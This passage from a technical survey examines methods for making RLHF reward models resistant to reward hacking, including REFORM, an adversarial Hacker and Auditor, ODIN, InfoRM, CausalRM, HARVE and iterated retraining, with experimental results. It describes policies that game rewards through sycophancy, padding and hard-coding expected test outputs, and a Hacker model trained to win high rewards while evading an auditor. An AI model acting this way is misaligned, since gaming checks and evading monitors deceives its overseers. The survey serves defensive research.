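where the last term keeps the text fluent. The result should be a good response with a low score. For the misaligned policy, REFORM picks the token with the highest reward plus α times the log-probability, which should give a bad response with a high score. (The paper prints a plus sign in the formula for the aligned policy as well, which would favour unlikely tokens.)

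Scoring unfinished responses is an approximation, because the reward model was trained on complete ones. It would also need 2,000 calls to the reward model for a 200-token response with k = 10. However, REFORM does not have to train a new adversarial policy by reinforcement learning.

Pathmanathan and Huang apply the search to the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss, which their earlier work found especially influential. They keep a new response only if the reward model misranks it, scoring a good variant below the original rejected response or a bad variant above the original chosen one. They then add the corrected pairs to the training data and retrain from scratch. Unlike Adv-RM, REFORM therefore also corrects the reward model where it underrates good responses.

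REFORM's weak point is its claim that a response keeps its label while the reward model steers it. Low scores are often deserved, so steering towards a low reward can make a response worse. For example, it could remove the explanation from an aligned policy's refusal of a dangerous request, or even the refusal itself. Choosing only from the policy's most likely tokens reduces this risk but does not remove it. When Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the labels still held, REFORM found errors on good responses more effectively than random changes or prompts about known attributes did, but it had no such advantage on bad responses. Pathmanathan and Huang used the generated pairs without human checks because of the cost, but note that people could label them.

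Pathmanathan and Huang ran their main experiments on 7-billion-parameter reward models and two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They altered the test responses with padding, repeated phrases, misspellings or capital letters and measured how far accuracy fell. On average, accuracy fell less with REFORM than with plain reward modelling or RRM, though capital letters were an exception. The version published at ACL puts the average improvement in robustness at 35 to 45 per cent (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026). REFORM enlarged the training set by a tenth, while RRM made it eight times as large.

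A different language model produced these alterations, so the improvement extended beyond the kind of text the search had generated. Gemini rated the policies trained with the new reward model about as harmless as before or slightly more so. Their answers became slightly less varied under DPO. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim general robustness, since no search through text can cover every possible failure.

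### Discounting suspicious rewards

The reward model can also stay as it is while another network decides how far to trust its scores. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two opponents for this purpose. The Hacker is a language model that learns to obtain high rewards without detection. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations, just before they become a score, and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. (*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2026) sets up a similar contest for models that check reasoning one step at a time.)

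The Hacker's reward is r + λ_A · log A, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text plausible. With the paper's setting of λ_A = 0.5, a response loses 0.05 when A is 90 per cent and 1.15 when A is 10 per cent. The Auditor trains on chosen responses from the preference data, labelled as genuine, and on the Hacker's responses, labelled as exploits. A store of past exploits keeps it able to recognise earlier exploits while it learns new ones.

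After the contest, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on the reward

r · A^γ.

In one test, genuine responses and exploits had nearly the same average proxy reward, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's average probabilities for them were 0.89 and 0.21 respectively. With γ = 2, a response at 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and one at 0.21 keeps 4 per cent. This works as a penalty only if the reward r is positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a fraction between 0 and 1 raises it. The developer therefore has to set the zero point of the reward scale, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine.

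The experiments covered three kinds of exploitation, including sycophancy and code gaming. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees with it. Code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Measure | Ordinary PPO | PPO with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 38.4% |
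| Average length | 347 tokens | 162 tokens |
| Code gaming | 61.3% | 19.6% |

Sycophancy ended close to its level of 36.2 per cent before reinforcement learning. The policy still learned a fair amount of code gaming, which had started at only 4.2 per cent.

Beigi and colleagues compared the Auditor with retraining the reward model on the same Hacker responses. Retraining did 13.9 points worse on code gaming. They explain that a policy can eventually get round a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. This explanation is incomplete, because the Auditor is also frozen during policy training, so a policy could in principle learn to get round it too.

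Labelling is a problem here, as it is for Adv-RM, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are actually good. Even with the best training objective for the Hacker, only 71 per cent of its attempted exploits were real. Beigi and colleagues therefore use a filter to select the Auditor's negative examples. The filter picks out responses with suspiciously high rewards whose internal representations fit poorly with the direction that marks preferred answers. With the filter, the probability that the Auditor scored a random genuine response above a random exploit rose from 0.74 to 0.82, and code gaming fell from 27.9 to 18.4 per cent.

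An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with probabilities of 0.75 to 0.77 on the same measure. When the Auditor was trained or tested on code gaming and the other exploit was different, the probabilities were only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. A new kind of exploit may therefore need its own Hacker and round of training.

The Auditor also inherits the flaws of the preference data. If chosen responses contain useless padding, its examples of genuine quality include padded responses. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures that come from this data. The Auditor also needs the reward model's internal activations, so it cannot protect a reward model that a developer can reach only through an outside service.

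### Edits that should never raise a score

Some labels need no judge at all. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into an answer or scrambling its letters hardly ever improves it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, build such edits into training for reward models and for the models that rank search results. For a response y and an edited copy y′, they add to the loss

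w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

If the edit lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, the term is zero. If the edit raises the score by 2, the term is 4w, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

The attacks use four methods: random changes to letters and words, token swaps that use the reward model's gradients, inserted sentences, and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD slightly shifts the tokens' numerical representations in the direction that raises the preference loss most. The combined version uses all four methods. The attacks in the next table repeatedly edit a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one, for up to 512 steps. The inserted-sentence attack instead succeeds if the insertion raises a chosen response's score. The reward models have 3 billion parameters, and all figures except the loss are percentages.

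| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences | Held-out loss | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 0.184 | 63.3 |
| Random edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 0.174 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 0.176 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 0.174 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 0.173 | 63.4 |
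| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 0.177 | 62.9 |

Training against one kind of edit protects best against that kind and less reliably against others. The combined version is the most robust overall, but swaps that a language model proposes as plausible still succeed 97 per cent of the time, though they take 83 steps on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues chose a large search budget because any of these reward models can look misleadingly safe with a small one.

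The training modestly improved RLHF results, even though these edits stay close to existing responses and reinforcement learning can take a policy far from them. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare their answers. With a KL penalty of 0.01, Gemini rated the policy from the combined reward model better on 46.3 per cent of prompts and the policy from the plain one better on 42.6 per cent. With a penalty of 0.02, the figures were 46.1 and 39.9 per cent.

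The policies trained with the combined reward model also stayed closer to the reference policy, but that alone probably doesn't explain their better answers. When Tamber and colleagues doubled the KL penalty in training with the plain reward model, the policy's lead over the original language model shrank from 0.29 to 0.21 on the judge's scale.

### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

None of these reward models lost much ordinary accuracy. REFORM's fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, those drops amount to three and nine pairs, too few to tell a real decline from chance. Tamber and colleagues' combined model scored 0.4 points lower on benchmarks, while its held-out loss improved.

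A stronger version, trained with heavier penalties on the edits, had a worse held-out loss than the plain reward model, but the policies trained with it beat those trained with the plain reward model. The judge found no significant difference between these policies and those from the medium-strength version. A developer using held-out loss, the usual standard, would have discarded the stronger version.

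Part of the reason may be that the loss measures confidence as well as ranking. If a reward model ranks a pair correctly with a score difference of 3, the loss is 0.05. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises that loss to 0.20. Tamber and colleagues rescale the rewards before policy training, so such a uniform change would not affect the policy. Confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the stronger version also ranked benchmark pairs less accurately than the medium one.

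A reward model can lose accuracy when it stops using a shortcut such as length. Suppose that a model can judge correctness in half of the held-out pairs and gets 90 per cent of those right. In the other half it sees no difference in correctness, but raters chose the longer response 80 per cent of the time. If the model also chooses the longer response in those pairs, its overall accuracy is 85 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if it ignores length and guesses. However, a policy cannot exploit a model that ignores length by padding its answers.

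Held-out accuracy may therefore fall after adversarial training either because the reward model dropped a shortcut that happened to predict the labels or because it learned from adversarial pairs with wrong labels. The earlier test, which compares a correct short answer with a wrong long one, can distinguish these causes, because dropping the shortcut raises accuracy on such pairs and learning from wrong labels generally does not.

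## Can a different loss or architecture do it without new data?

A different loss or architecture can make a reward model harder to exploit without new comparisons, but developers must then supply the information that the comparisons lack. They usually do this by assuming what a shortcut looks like, and sometimes by adding a small set of labelled examples. These methods take little compute compared with a full ensemble, because developers still train one reward model and the policy still receives one score per response. How well they work depends on whether the assumption fits the shortcut that the policy finds.

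### A separate head for length

The strongest assumption is that developers already know the shortcut and can measure it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, make this assumption about length. Their reward model has two heads on one backbone, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The Bradley–Terry loss uses the sum of the two scores:

−log σ(r_Q(x, y⁺) + r_L(x, y⁺) − r_Q(x, y⁻) − r_L(x, y⁻)).

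If raters favour long answers, the length head can account for that, so the quality head doesn't have to. Two further terms divide the work between the heads. The first is

|corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L),

where L is the number of tokens in a response and corr is the correlation across a training batch. It pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The second term, |w_Q · w_L|, makes the two heads' weight vectors perpendicular, so that they read different directions in the shared features. After training, developers discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

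Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 22,000 comparisons of conversations. A rank correlation between reward and length was 0.42 for the plain reward model and about 0.01 for the quality head. Held-out accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent.

The quality head can still favour longer responses even when its correlation with length is near zero. On held-out pairs, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time when the chosen response was longer, but only 45.4 per cent of the time when the rejected response was longer. Since the chosen response was longer in 66 per cent of pairs, the quality head must have picked the longer response about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 78 per cent for the plain reward model.

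One possible reason is that the loss measures correlation across prompts, while a policy gains reward by changing its response to a single prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 10 and 20 words, and another has responses of 210 and 220 words. If the reward is 0.5 for the longer response to each prompt and −0.5 for the shorter one, its correlation with length over the four responses is only 0.05, but a policy could still raise its reward by padding.

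Penalising correlation with length can also cause the opposite mistake, where the reward marks down longer answers even when people care only about correctness. Suppose correctness c and length l both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5 because correct answers tend to need more words. A reward equal to c then has a correlation of 0.5 with length, so the loss penalises it. The reward c − 0.5l has no correlation with length, but it subtracts half a point for every extra unit of length.

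Policies trained with ODIN still did better than those trained with the plain reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 300 open-ended prompts, and Chen and colleagues used the best result each method reached at a given average length. ODIN did better with both PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, although the plain reward model had the larger tuning budget, including runs with a length penalty. Eight college students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

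Length is an unusually easy shortcut to measure because software can count tokens. To treat sycophancy the same way, developers would need a reliable sycophancy score for each training response, which probably means new labels or another model. Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of exploitation to future work.

### Compressing what the reward can use

Developers can use InfoRM without naming the shortcut. Miao, Ding and colleagues extend their 2024 method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). They put an information bottleneck, a layer that limits how much information can pass through, between the backbone and the reward.

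For each response, an encoder produces K means μ_i and K standard deviations σ_i. Training draws K numbers from the corresponding normal distributions, and a small network turns those numbers into a reward. The loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + β · [B(y⁺) + B(y⁻)],

where B(y) = ½ · Σ(μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − log σ_i²).

B is the KL divergence between the response's distributions and standard normal ones. If one of the K numbers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response, it carries no information and adds nothing to B. A number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.82 nats to B, which adds 0.08 to the loss at β = 0.1. Keeping a feature therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds.

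InfoRM's bottleneck removes features that are unrelated to the labels, but shortcuts do predict the labels. A rule that picks the longer response and is right 80 per cent of the time can lower the preference loss from 0.69 to 0.50 on its own. In the earlier example, where correctness and length always rise together, both predict the labels equally well, so the bottleneck does not favour correctness. InfoRM therefore depends on shortcuts predicting the labels less well than quality does for the same amount of information.

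Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It raised accuracy over plain reward modelling by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench, but by at most 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model.

The differences between policies were much larger. With Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM on 71.1 per cent of helpfulness prompts and the one trained with the plain reward model on 13.4 per cent. But neither policy had a KL penalty. With one added to the plain runs, GPT-4 preferred the plain reward model's policy on 37.8 per cent of harmlessness prompts and InfoRM's on 29.7 per cent. The plain reward model's policy also did better with Llama 3, by a smaller margin, while InfoRM's still did better with Llama 2 and Mistral. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remains on harmlessness prompts.

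### A warning from unusual responses

The compressed representation also offers a way to detect exploitation during policy training. Let s be a response's K numbers, and let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of these numbers over the reference policy's responses. Miao and colleagues measure how unusual a response is by its Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)),

which measures the distance from the mean in standard deviations and allows for correlations between the numbers. If the reference policy's representations are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, called chi-squared. Miao and colleagues flag a response if fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary responses would be as far from the mean. In a space of 128 dimensions, an ordinary response has a D of about 11.3, and the cut-off is about 13.0.

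In training against the plain reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The outliers largely matched the responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. This pattern did not appear in the plain reward model's own representations, where many outliers were harmless.

Developers can use the flag to stop training early, or subtract γ · D from the reward so that the policy avoids unusual responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with this penalty on 34.8 per cent of harmlessness prompts and the policy trained with InfoRM alone on 19.6 per cent.

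The flag marks unusual responses, which may include very good answers that look unlike anything the reference policy writes. It could also miss exploitation when each response looks ordinary on its own, as might happen with the overuse of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task. Miao and colleagues checked the flag against judgements from GPT-4, which they had given guidelines based on known problems such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The check therefore provides little evidence about how well the flag detects unfamiliar exploits.

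### Two channels and an adversary

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, add a second channel to InfoRM's bottleneck. Like RRM, their method, CausalRM, starts from a causal graph. It splits the backbone's output h into two parts: 128 numbers z_c for the features that cause people's preferences, and 512 numbers z_n for everything else. Only z_c determines the reward. The loss is

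L_pref + λ₁ · B(z_c) + λ₂ · B(z_n) + λ₃ · ‖h − ĥ‖² − λ₄ · L_adv.

L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss, and B is the same penalty as in InfoRM, summed over both responses. The third penalty keeps the two parts informative by requiring that together they can produce a close copy ĥ of the backbone's output. L_adv is the Bradley–Terry loss of an extra head, the adversary, which predicts people's preferences from z_n alone. The adversary learns to lower L_adv, while the encoder and the backbone learn to raise it, which removes information about preferences from z_n. The extra layers add about 7 million weights to a 7-billion-parameter model.

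These terms sort features by whether they predict the labels, which does not establish that a feature is a cause. If raters tend to choose longer answers, length predicts their choices. The adversary then pushes length out of z_n, but the copying requirement favours keeping it somewhere, and the only place left is z_c, which determines the reward.

The experiments are more encouraging than this argument suggests. In one, Yang and colleagues added the phrase from the RRM test, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80 per cent of chosen responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones in the training data. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94 per cent of the time. They then added the phrase to test responses at random.

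Compared with training on unaltered data, the plain reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7. The loss does not explain why CausalRM made so little use of such a reliable cue. The bottleneck may be part of the reason, since InfoRM's accuracy also fell much less than the plain reward model's.

On ordinary dialogue data, CausalRM's accuracy was 72.3 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for plain reward modelling. On dialogue benchmarks from other sources, it was 62.3 per cent, compared with 59.7 per cent. The policies trained with the two reward models differed more. Qwen3-Max, a language model acting as judge, preferred the CausalRM policy on 54.8 per cent of familiar prompts and the plain reward model's policy on 12.1 per cent. On prompts from other sources, the figures were 51.3 and 16.1 per cent.

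### Steadier hidden states

Two other methods look for the problem in the hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its output. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) starts from the concern that reward training damages useful features from pretraining. The new reward head begins with random weights, and training through it can distort the features beneath. The method, called GRM, therefore keeps the original text-generation head beside the reward head and trains both:

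(1 − α) · L_pref + α · L_text.

In its simplest form, L_text keeps the model good at predicting the chosen responses. It needs no new text, because those responses are already in the preference data. GRM improved accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons and reduced over-optimisation in policy experiments that used a gold reward model.

GRM is based on the assumption that features which help a model write text also help it judge unfamiliar text. This is plausible, but a loss that protects pretrained features does nothing to remove unwanted ones, such as the value biases that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining.

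Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, blame over-optimisation on hidden states whose lengths as vectors vary too much. A linear head computes w · h, so a hidden state that points in the same direction but is twice as long gets twice the score. A response can therefore receive an extreme reward just because its hidden state is large. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds the term

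λ · (sum of all scores in the batch)².

This is looser than Eisenstein and colleagues' similar term, which applies to each pair separately. If one pair has scores of 3 and 1 and another has −1 and −3, the batch sums to zero and incurs no penalty, even though neither pair sums to zero.

The new term doesn't rule out any ranking, because it can be satisfied by shifting every score by the same constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Any benefit has to come from the term's effect on the hidden states during training. The reward model could still have a modest but consistent preference for long answers, since that doesn't require extreme scores.

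Hong and colleagues tested their method in policy training with 8-billion-parameter reward models, where it shortened answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 40 per cent and raised the win rate by 7 per cent. Their reward model also beat the accuracy of the best earlier models of its size by more than 5 per cent on difficult preference benchmarks.

### Editing a finished reward model

The method that needs the least compute, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), changes only the reward head after training. It looks for directions in the hidden states that correspond to known exploits and reduces the head's response to them. This requires pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other contains a known kind of flaw but otherwise looks much the same. *HARVE* keeps the pairs that fool the reward model.

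For each kind of flaw, the average difference between the flawed and correct responses' hidden states gives a direction v. If P is the projection onto all the directions found in this way, the new head is

w_new = w − α · P · w.

Suppose the hidden state has only two features, correctness and polish, and the reward model weights them equally, w = (1, 1). A correct but plain answer (1, 0) scores 1, and a wrong but polished one (0, 2) scores 2. Subtracting the correct answer from the wrong one gives (−1, 2). With α = 1, the edit changes the weights to (1.2, 0.6), and both answers score 1.2. With α = 1.25, the weights become (1.25, 0.5), and the correct answer scores 1.25 while the wrong one scores 1.

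In general, the edit multiplies the head's response to each direction v by 1 − α, so α = 1 gives the two responses in the average fooled pair equal scores, and only a larger α reverses their order. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for all eight reward models they edited.

An α above 1 also makes the head reward a move in the opposite direction. For one Mistral-based model, α was 2.50, so this reward is one and a half times as strong as the original reward for the exploit. If the exploit was to drop necessary caveats, a policy might now gain reward by adding unnecessary ones. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy against any edited reward model, so this risk is untested.

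They built a benchmark, RewardHackBench, to find the directions and test the edits. It has 1,203 pairs in 13 categories, of which 419 come from an existing benchmark. The other 784 concern law, policy and compliance and took considerable expert work:

1. Two attorneys admitted to the New York bar wrote or revised the questions and correct answers, using examples from language models and existing legal benchmarks.
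2. GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure.
3. Three American law students reviewed every pair under the attorneys' supervision.

In one example, a tenant has withheld rent because of mould and poor heating and asks about possible defences. The flawed answer reads much like the correct one but cites fabricated or unsupported legal authority.

Before editing, the eight reward models preferred the correct answer in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the test pairs. Size alone did not determine accuracy, since one model with 3 billion parameters did better than one with 20 billion. A 3-billion-parameter GRM model scored 74.2 per cent overall but only 21.4 per cent when the flawed answer was missing its legal caveats. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same Llama model, scored 75.7 per cent in that category. The two models differ in their training data as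 well as their losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GRM's loss, but keeping the text-generation loss did not prevent this failure.

For each reward model, Liu, Bo and colleagues targeted the three or four legal categories where it did worst. They report an average gain of 21.1 points in these categories, but the individual results in their main table average 24.0. They also state that the other categories improved for all eight models, but in the table three models got slightly worse in those categories.

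The edit beat fine-tuning on the same flawed pairs by 13.7 points, but the fine-tuning was light and left the reward head frozen, which is the part HARVE changes. RM-Bench scores rose for seven of the eight models. These gains are not a fully independent test, because Liu, Bo and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α.

### What replaces the new comparisons

HARVE needs no gradient updates, but it needs labelled data. The directions come from a training set of 157 pairs, and another 79 pairs help to set α. Each target category has about 20 training pairs, of which the reward model gets only nine wrong on average, and some directions are based on just three. Correcting for a new kind of exploit would require new examples, and in a field such as law, experts would have to check them.

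| Method | What replaces new comparisons | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | A known shortcut that software can measure | Two loss weights |
| InfoRM | An assumption that quality uses information more efficiently than shortcuts do | β and the number of dimensions |
| CausalRM | An assumption that the loss will separate causes from other features | Four loss weights and the size of each part |
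| GRM | An assumption that features for writing text also help to judge it | α |
| Batch-wise regularisation | An assumption that extreme scores come from the size of hidden states | λ |
| HARVE | Labelled examples of each exploit | α for each reward model |

As with adversarial training, ordinary held-out accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings. ODIN lowered it by 0.9 points, so a developer who chose the loss weights by that measure alone would set them to zero. With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM was also slightly less accurate on familiar data than the plain reward model. Comparisons that separate quality from the shortcut and policy runs scored by an outside judge are better guides, but they require some of the work that the methods were meant to avoid.

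### When the policy finds another shortcut

Yang and colleagues trained four reward models on mathematics and then trained a policy against each. Their results show how badly training can go when a policy finds a weakness that the method does not remove. GoalRM is an earlier method that adds a contrastive loss to help the reward model distinguish good responses from bad ones. The reward-model columns give the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, and the policy columns give the percentage of problems solved.

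| Reward model | Reward model, familiar problems | Reward model, other problems | Policy, familiar problems | Policy, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Plain | 67.9 | 83.0 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

The MATH score of the policy trained with InfoRM fell from 53.3 to 24.9 per cent on that set of competition problems. Yang and colleagues found that the policy often wrote truncated solutions without the boxed final answer that the marking software looks for. Part of the fall may therefore reflect missing answers more than wrong reasoning, but unfinished solutions are still poor, and the reward model kept giving them high scores.

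In this test, the reward models other than CausalRM tended to give longer solutions lower scores, the reverse of the usual length bias. A developer checking only for padded answers would have missed this.

InfoRM might not fail on mathematics if it were tuned for it. Yang and colleagues used its recommended settings, and Miao and colleagues' own experiments covered dialogue and summaries. But there was almost no sign of the failure in InfoRM's accuracy. It ranked pairs nearly as well as the plain reward model, within two points on both sets of problems. GoalRM, whose policy improved a great deal, was no more accurate than InfoRM on the unfamiliar problems.

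## Does retraining on the policy's own outputs keep the reward model accurate?

Retraining on the policy's own outputs makes the reward model more accurate on the policy's current responses, but that accuracy fades as the policy changes again. Developers therefore have to repeat the retraining, and the quality of the new labels limits how much each round helps. People usually supply these labels, but several recent methods try to avoid new human labelling by reweighting old comparisons or letting the reward model label its own training data.

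### Sample, label, retrain, repeat

Developers call the full procedure iterated RLHF. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons collected so far.
2. Train the policy against it for a limited time.
3. Sample responses from the new policy and have people, or a stronger model, compare them.
4. Add these comparisons to the data and start again.

Adv-RM also works in rounds, but it finishes them before policy training and gets its samples from a specially trained attacker. Iterated RLHF samples from the policy itself, so its samples contain the reward model errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

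In the earlier example, the reward model overrated 0.1 per cent of the reference policy's responses, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one overrated response. Once the policy has shifted so that 10 per cent of its responses are overrated, a new sample of the same size contains about 100, which gives labellers enough examples to correct the error.

The Donsker–Varadhan bound gives a more general reason to retrain. It limits the possible error by an amount that grows with the KL divergence from a starting distribution, and it holds for any starting distribution. After a round that ends with policy π₁, developers can therefore measure further drift from π₁ instead of π₀, which divides one long drift into several shorter ones. This helps only if the retrained reward model makes few large errors on π₁'s responses, which requires correct labels for them.

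### Simulated rounds with a perfect labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates this retraining loop, with a gold reward model supplying the labels in every round. The experiments vary how to combine data from different rounds, which reward model to use and how to initialise the policy each round.

Training the reward model only on the newest comparisons keeps the data close to the current policy, but the reward model may stop penalizing an earlier exploit, which the policy can then return to. Keeping all the comparisons avoids this but gives the new ones less influence. Developers can use the newest reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones, which may make different errors. Continuing to train the current policy preserves its progress and any bad behavior it has learned, while restarting from the original model discards both.

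Over-optimisation decreased across iterations as the reward models came closer to the gold model. Improvements began to level off after three iterations, and no setting eliminated over-optimisation. Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could be optimised. This suggests that a better reward model does not reliably correct a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

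The simulation is favourable to retraining, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, however strange the policy's responses become.

### Four months of new data at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, retraining the reward models as new conversations arrived. Annotators compared responses by how engaging they were.

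The table shows the percentage of comparisons in each new batch on which the reward model agreed with the annotators, before and after that batch was added to its training data. In static comparisons, annotators read an existing conversation and judged its final responses, while in interactive ones they chatted with the character and judged each turn.

| New batch | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
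|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| November 2024 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| December 2024 | 61.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 66.9 |

Before retraining, the reward model was barely better than chance on the new interactive comparisons. Retraining with each new batch raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points, while accuracy on older batches stayed about the same or rose slightly. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to annotation guidelines that hardly changed, so new labels did not contradict old ones.

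Retraining improved accuracy much less on the next batch. After two rounds of additional data, the November reward model still got only 61.9 per cent of December's static comparisons right. Policy drift is one possible reason, but the users, their prompts and the product also changed from month to month.

Noisy labels also lower these figures. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. For reward models that score each response separately, training raised accuracy from 59.0 to at most 60.2 per cent when tested on one randomly chosen label per pair, and from 66.8 to as much as 71.0 per cent on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A developer who tested only on single labels could easily conclude that retraining had achieved nothing.

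The loop did not prevent over-optimisation within a round. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. The one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a week-long test with real users, the number of people engaging hardly changed and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

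The team then took smaller steps, aiming for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treating anything above 65 as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 improved engagement again. This record supports using short rounds and checking each one against outside evidence, in this case the behaviour of real users. But engagement is a commercial goal, and people can spend longer with a chatbot without getting better answers from it.

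### Giving old comparisons new weights

New human labels take time and money, so some methods try to adapt the reward model to the current policy without them. One is off-policy corrected reward modelling, which Ackermann and others introduced in 2025. It uses importance weighting to keep the reward model consistent with the policy's changing distribution, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026).

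In its standard form, importance weighting multiplies the loss on an old pair by

[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] · [π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)],

where π₀ is the policy that wrote the pair and π is the current policy. Pairs that the current policy would often write count for more, and pairs it would rarely write count for less. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs then equals the ordinary loss on new pairs from the current policy, provided that people would label them in the same way.

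In the earlier example, the policy moved from 0.1 to 10 per cent overrated responses, so an overrated response is now 100 times as likely as before and an ordinary one 0.9 times as likely. Among 100,000 old pairs, about 200 contain one response of each kind. Each of these pairs gets a weight of about 90 (100 × 0.9), which raises their combined share of the total weight from 0.2 to 18 per cent. Ranking them incorrectly therefore adds much more to the reward model's training loss than before.

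The drawback of reweighting is that the reward model then depends heavily on a few labels, including any that are wrong. The 100,000 weighted pairs carry about as much information as 5,800 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). If the policy moves entirely into the overrated group, only pairs with two overrated responses keep any weight. The old data would contain 0.1 such pairs on average, so there would probably be none to reweight.

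Importance weights also cannot add information missing from the old comparisons. In the example where correctness and length always rise together, every pair constrains only the sum of the two feature weights, and changing the pair's importance weight does not alter that. Importance weighting is therefore most useful when the policy has drifted a little and the old data contain some examples of its new behaviour.

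### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead propose R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states for each response as an additional input. They found that hidden states were more similar between two responses with the same preference label than between two with different labels. They conclude that these states contain information about quality that an ordinary reward model does not use.

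R2M uses an attention layer to pick out the relevant parts of the hidden states and combine them with the reward model's own summary of the response. Early in training the reward depends mostly on that summary, and the hidden states gradually gain influence. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the attention layer and the reward head, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole reward model.

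The labels come from the reward model itself. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and R2M treats the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The loss is

0.7 · (Bradley–Terry loss) + 0.3 · (entropy of the group's scores).

The entropy term is meant to widen the differences between scores when the responses have become similar. But R2M standardises the scores within each group before computing the entropy, so doubling every difference leaves the term unchanged. The term instead favours a group in which one response scores well above the rest.

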